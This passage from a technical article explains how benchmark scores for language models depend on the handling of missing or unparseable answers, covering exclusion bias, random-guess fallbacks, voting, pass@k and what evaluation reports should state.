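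If every missing answer could be recovered, accuracy would lie between c/N, if all of them were wrong, and (c + N − v)/N, if all were right. This range is as wide as the share of missing answers, which is 10 points for A and 1 point for B. B's range lies entirely inside A's, so the extracted answers are not enough to tell which model is better.

They do show what the ranking depends on. Let x be the share of A's missing answers that would be correct, and y the same share for B. A scores higher if 720 + 100x is greater than 742 + 10y, or

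x > 0.22 + 0.1y.

A is therefore ahead if more than 32% of its missing answers would be correct, regardless of how many of B's would be, and behind if fewer than 22% would be. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, which is between these limits, so that rule produces a near tie.

The range accounts only for missing answers, not for extraction errors in the other answers or for sampling error. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of about 74% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so B's lead of 2.2 points when missing answers count as wrong could be due to chance.

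### Why excluding questions is biased

Missing answers are usually more common on hard questions, because most reasoning models loop more on hard problems and long solutions are more likely to reach the token limit. Excluding missing answers therefore removes hard questions from the test, and it removes the most from the model that most often fails to answer. Exclusion would do little harm if missing answers were spread randomly across questions.

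Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 400 are hard. Model A answers all the easy ones and gets 90% right. The extractor finds an answer from the model for only 300 of the hard ones, and 60% of those answers are right.

| Questions | Number | Answers found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Hard | 400 | 300 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 720 |

Excluding the 100 missing answers gives an accuracy of 80.0%. If they had been right as often as the answers to the other hard questions, accuracy would be 78.0%. Even that is probably too high, because the missing answers are likely to belong to the hardest questions. If only 20% of the missing answers were right, accuracy would be 74.0%.

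The general formula uses two quantities for each question: u, the chance that the model gives an answer the extractor can find, and r, the chance that such an answer is correct. Across many questions, exclusion gives approximately

average of r + covariance(u, r) / average of u.

The covariance is positive if the model answers more often where it is more accurate. In the example it is 0.018, and dividing by 0.9 gives the two extra percentage points. The covariance can also be negative. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on easy AIME problems, frequently after finding the answer, so excluding unusable answers could make such a model look worse than it is.

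Retrying can remove this bias, because with enough attempts the hard questions also get answers and count fully toward accuracy. It works only if the model samples its responses, since greedy decoding would produce the same failure again. It also gives extra computation to the model that fails most, and the attempts that finish may not be typical of the model's responses to that question.

The clinical-notes experiment by Neveditsin and colleagues gives direct evidence that failures are not random. They divide the number of parseable outputs by the total number of documents, so failed outputs still count. In their regression, 1,000 extra words in a note cut the odds of a valid output by more than half. Outputs for physicians' notes also failed more often than those for nursing notes of the same length, apparently because physicians' notes contain dense strings of laboratory values. A score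 based only on valid outputs would therefore give too little weight to long notes and physicians' notes.

In some outputs the software could find no structured object, usually because the model had repeated itself endlessly. These failures made up 45.5% of parse errors when the prompt asked for one category of information, such as medications, but only 2.4% when it asked for anything medically relevant. Most of the remaining errors were syntax mistakes, such as missing quotation marks. The usable-answer rate can therefore fall by the same amount under two prompts for very different reasons.

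Comparing two models only on the questions both answered gives them the same test, but the hardest questions will still be missing from it.

### Exclusion in published tests

The most extreme published case comes from a CTI-Bench task in which models identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. Berriche and colleagues found that the software could parse only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark excludes missing answers, so it reported 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. The model scored 70.9% after the researchers standardized the prompt, settings and grading. Reporting the range from 0.2% to 100% would have been more informative than reporting either score alone, because a range that wide shows that the original run measured almost nothing.

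Another benchmark, AthenaBench, includes a task that asks for a code describing a vulnerability's severity. The original scoring left out any response the software could not parse. When Berriche and colleagues gave those responses the worst possible score instead, nine of the ten models lost points. The median loss among the nine was 55.9 points, and the largest was 85.4.

A stated exclusion rule may also differ from what the software does. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers. They write that they exclude responses from which their software cannot extract an answer. But their published pseudocode adds every response to the total, which in effect counts missing answers as wrong.

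The researchers' extraction rules also make it harder to distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. For sorting, the software accepts only the correctly sorted list, so it treats a wrongly sorted list as a missing answer. If it then excluded such responses, any model that sorted even one list correctly would score 100% on sorting. The rules for division and for finding the most frequent number have the same flaw. A model that scored 100% on these three of the 14 tasks would average at least 21%, but Llama 3.2 1B averaged 16%, so the researchers probably did not exclude responses in this way. The paper does not make clear what they did instead.

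Srivastava and colleagues report a success rate of 98.7% for their extractor and divide the failures into three groups:

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Several contradictory answers | 47% |
| An answer buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker | 31% |
| Pathological output, such as one character repeated endlessly | 22% |

The paper introduces these figures with a check of 500 responses, but 1.3% of 500 is six or seven failures, too few to produce those percentages. The figures may come from a larger set, since the paper gives the same success rate for all 2.1 million responses.

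The defense offered for excluding these failures, that they are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations", is a better argument for counting them as wrong. A model should not be marked down when a parser loses a good answer, but when the model contradicts itself or repeats one character up to the output limit, excluding the question hides that failure.

Exclusion is especially misleading when the experiment itself causes the missing answers. Srivastava and colleagues limited Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%. If they had excluded the responses that were cut off before giving an answer, the measured fall would have been smaller. The responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all must have come close to the limit, and many of the answers the software found probably came from unfinished reasoning.

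### Setting a minimum usable-answer rate

Another approach is to withhold certain conclusions when too many answers are missing. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) asked eight models to write more tersely and measured how this affected cost and accuracy. They credit terseness with an accuracy gain only when the extractor found at least 95% of the answers in the model's normal output. They report the other gains but label them as possible effects of extraction.

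Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 35.3 points when it wrote tersely, but its usable-answer rate also rose, from 49% to 88%. If 90.5% of the extracted answers were right under both conditions, the 39-point rise in the usable-answer rate would account for the whole gain. If 80% were right, it would account for 31 points. Many of the missing answers were probably lost to truncation, because under the normal prompt the model was told to reason step by step in full sentences, with a limit of 400 tokens.

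The 95% threshold limits this problem but doesn't remove it. When missing answers count as wrong, a rise in the usable-answer rate from 95% to 100% can still increase accuracy by as much as 5 points. The threshold is therefore adequate for a claimed gain of 20 points but not for a gain of 2 points.

### Random guesses in grading software

Some grading programs replace a missing answer with a guess. The software in *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds neither, it picks one of the options at random.

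Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47, so the guesses add less to a score than they would on a four-option test. A guess is right about 11% of the time, so a model that never produced a readable answer would score about 11%. The lowest score in the original results was 15.9%, for Gemma 2B. The guesses matter less for strong models, since one with 5% of its answers missing would gain only about half a point.

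*VLMEvalKit*, a program for testing models on images and text, has a similar step in its code for CMMMU, a Chinese-language test. The code counts how often the response mentions each option's letter or wording and returns the most frequent option. If the response mentions no option, the code picks one at random. The next line, now disabled, would have returned an empty answer instead.

Comments in such code don't reliably describe what it does. In the grading code for *InfoChartQA*, a set of questions about charts, a comment describes a random choice at the same point, but the code below it returns the word "None" followed by a random number. No option has such a label, so the answer would presumably count as wrong.

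Replacing unusable answers with random guesses keeps a model that fails to answer from scoring below chance. The main drawback is that the results file then contains a letter for every question, so unless the software marks the guesses, nobody can later work out the usable-answer rate or apply a different scoring rule.

### Voting and repeated sampling

In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the evaluator takes the most common answer. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tested this on MATH. When they increased the number of votes from 2 to 32, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate fell from 45.1% to 21.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 9.4% to 3.9%.

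Missing answers can account for part of the gain from voting over several responses. If a model's readable answers are always correct but one response in five has no readable answer, a single attempt scores 80% on average. With 32 votes, at least one response will almost certainly have a readable answer, so the score rises to nearly 100% even though the readable answers are no more accurate.

The result also depends on how the software treats missing answers in the vote. Suppose five attempts at a question produce two votes for B, which is correct, and three missing answers.

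| Treatment of missing answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | B wins by two votes to none |
| Treat "no answer" as a candidate | "No answer" wins by three votes to two |
| Replace each with a random letter from A to D | B wins outright 67% of the time, ties 28% and loses 5% |

Ignoring missing answers is the most sensible of the three, but it can distort a vote in the same way that exclusion distorts accuracy. Suppose that, without a token limit, 12 of 20 attempts would reach the right answer, B, and 8 would reach a wrong one, C. If the correct method takes longer, a limit might cut off 8 of the 12 attempts for B and only 1 of the 8 for C. C would then win by 7 votes to 4, and more attempts would make that result more certain. A limit can also favor the right answer. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's wrong responses were about twice as long as its right ones, so a limit would mostly remove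 wrong votes.

Evaluators also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of giving a readable, correct answer, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k can hide a high rate of missing answers or exaggerate its importance, depending on where the missing answers occur. In the next table, half of all attempts produce no answer, and 60% of the remaining attempts are correct.

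| Where answers are missing | One attempt | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|
| On half the attempts at every question | 30% | 97% |
| On every attempt at half the questions | 30% | 50% |

If unusable answers are scattered across questions, sampling each question several times eliminates almost all of them, but resampling doesn't help with questions that fail every time. The average rate of unusable answers doesn't distinguish between these cases, so evaluators need to count missing answers for each question.

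Evaluations that report pass@k should never replace unreadable answers with random guesses. With ten guesses per question, a model that never gave a readable answer could score 94% on a four-option test and 65% on a ten-option test, because at least one guess would be right that often.

### When one response fails in several ways

A looping response usually reaches the token limit, and a response that reaches the limit usually lacks the answer template. An evaluator could count the same response as a loop, a truncation and a format failure. If the counts overlap, their sum does not measure how many answers are missing.

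Suppose 100 of model A's responses are missing answers. Of these, 40 looped until they reached the limit, 20 reached the limit while still making progress, and 40 finished but didn't follow the template. Counting every label gives 40 loops, 60 truncations and 100 responses without the template, or 200 labels for 100 responses. To count each response once, an evaluator can label it by its earliest failure. A loop that reached the limit then counts only as a loop, and a response cut off while making progress counts only as a truncation.

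Labels describe what happened, but they don't show how many answers a given remedy would recover. To measure that, the evaluator has to apply the remedy and score the responses again. Suppose a longer limit lets 15 of the 20 unfinished responses reach an answer, but 5 of those answers don't follow the template. The original extractor can then read only 10 of them, while a looser extractor that accepts any finished answer can read all 15.

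| Change | Answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Longer limit only | 10 |
| Looser extractor only | 40 |
| Both | 55 |

The two changes together recover five more answers than the sum of their separate effects, because five responses needed both. An evaluator could split those five equally between the two changes, which gives 12.5 answers to the limit and 42.5 to the extractor, but the full table is easier to understand.

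Berriche and colleagues distinguish changes that only require rescoring stored responses from changes that require new responses. Applying another extractor to the same text isolates the extractor's effect exactly. A new prompt or different decoding settings change the text itself, so other things may change too. An evaluator can often test several token limits from one run by using the longest limit and then cutting the stored text at shorter lengths, as long as the model was not told the limit.

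Grading errors can also partly cancel out, so an evaluator who checks only the total score may think the grading is nearly right. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared text patterns with a judge model, Llama-3 1B's multiple-choice score was only 0.9 points too low, because it lost 2.6 points when the software missed correct answers but gained 1.7 in the matching step.

### Whether a failed format shows a lack of ability

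There is a reasonable case for counting every missing answer as wrong. The template is part of the task, so a model that cannot follow it has failed part of the task. All models receive the same instruction, and writing "Final answer: B" is much easier than solving most of the problems.

A format failure is not evidence that a model lacks knowledge if a reader can still see which answer it chose. Llama-3 70B, for example, had solved nearly all the GSM8K problems on which the software found no answer. When the software finds no answer after a loop, however, there is often none to credit, and the loop is some evidence that the model could not solve the problem. But this evidence is specific to the token limit and decoding rule used, and the model might have produced an answer under other settings.

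A low usable-answer rate does not always mean that a model is bad at following instructions. In SecEval, a security test, the general instructions ask for all correct answers, but some questions are worded as if there were only one. Berriche and colleagues found that eight models gave a single option on 10% to 33% of the questions that required several. Those responses got no credit even if the chosen option was correct. A model that followed the question's wording broke the general instruction, and it is hard to say which it should have followed. Also, a test that repeats one template 1,000 times measures compliance with only one instruction. To measure instruction following, an evaluator needs many kinds of clear instructions and a separate score.

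For a company that uses a model in a product, the relevant difference is often between a missing answer and a wrong one. Software can detect a missing answer and try again, or pass the question to a person. A wrong answer may go unnoticed. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a missing one 0, and a wrong one costs w. The total value is

c − w(v − c).

Model A gives 180 wrong answers and model B gives 248.

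| Cost of a wrong answer (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 742 |
| 1/3 | 660 | 659.3 |
| 1 | 540 | 494 |

If the penalty w for a wrong answer is zero, the ranking is the same as when missing answers are counted as wrong, and B is better. With four options, a penalty of 1/3 gives the same ranking as replacing missing answers with random guesses. A is better whenever w is above 22/68, or about 0.32. Most products call for a larger penalty than that, so A could well be the better choice even though it has more missing answers.

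If each missing answer also costs m, perhaps because a person has to deal with it, A is better only when 68w is greater than 22 + 90m. When w is 1, A is better only if a missing answer costs less than about half as much as a wrong one. Loops are especially expensive because the company pays for every token up to the limit and then has to start again.

Different purposes therefore call for different rules:

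| What the test should measure | Answer outside the template | No answer in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or reasoning | Extract it by other means and mark it | Count as wrong, with a generous token limit |
| Instruction following | Count as a failure to follow the format | Report separately |
| Usefulness in a product | Treat it as the product's software would | Include the cost of retries or human help |

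Excluding unusable answers helps show how far to trust an answer when the model gives one. A user who can see that an answer is missing may care about this more than about overall accuracy. But c/v, the accuracy on usable answers, should be reported with v/N, the share of questions that got a usable answer, because a model that answers only two questions in a thousand, both correctly, has a c/v of 100%.

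For a general test of knowledge or reasoning, the best single figure is c/N, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, calculated after a careful attempt to recover answers outside the template. It counts every question, so a model can't raise its score by giving unusable answers to the hard ones. The second extractor must be able to return "no answer", because some language models used for extraction supply an answer of their own when they find none.

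### What a report should state

Readers can apply most of these rules themselves if they know N, v and c, but a percentage alone is not enough. From the three numbers they can calculate accuracy with and without the missing answers, the effect of random guessing, and the full range.

The written description of a test is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation. The CyberMetric paper, for example, specifies random sampling at temperature 1, but the published program uses greedy decoding. For the security model Primus-Merged, the choice between these methods changed the score by 40 points and the mark on 274 of the 500 questions. Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt, the working code for extraction and scoring, the treatment of missing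 answers, and the rate of invalid responses. They also recommend keeping the raw responses so that others can rescore them without running the model.

A report of a test score should state:

- the number of questions, extracted answers and correct answers for each model;
- how the score treats missing answers, including any random guesses;
- the token limit, the decoding settings, and how many responses reached the limit;
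- how many missing answers came from loops, other truncation, format failures and refusals, with each response counted once;
- the extractor's code or prompt, and how often people agreed with it on a sample that includes responses where it found nothing;
- the number of retries, and for majority voting, what happened to empty votes;
- whether the ranking changes when missing answers are treated differently.

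Model A answered 720 of 1,000 questions correctly (72.0%), and the extractor found no answer in 100 responses. Of those 100, 40 looped until they reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, 20 reached the limit without looping, and 40 finished but did not follow the template. If a second extractor read the 40 finished responses and found 30 correct, accuracy would be 75.0% with the 60 responses that reached the limit counted as wrong, and 81.0% with all 60 counted as correct.
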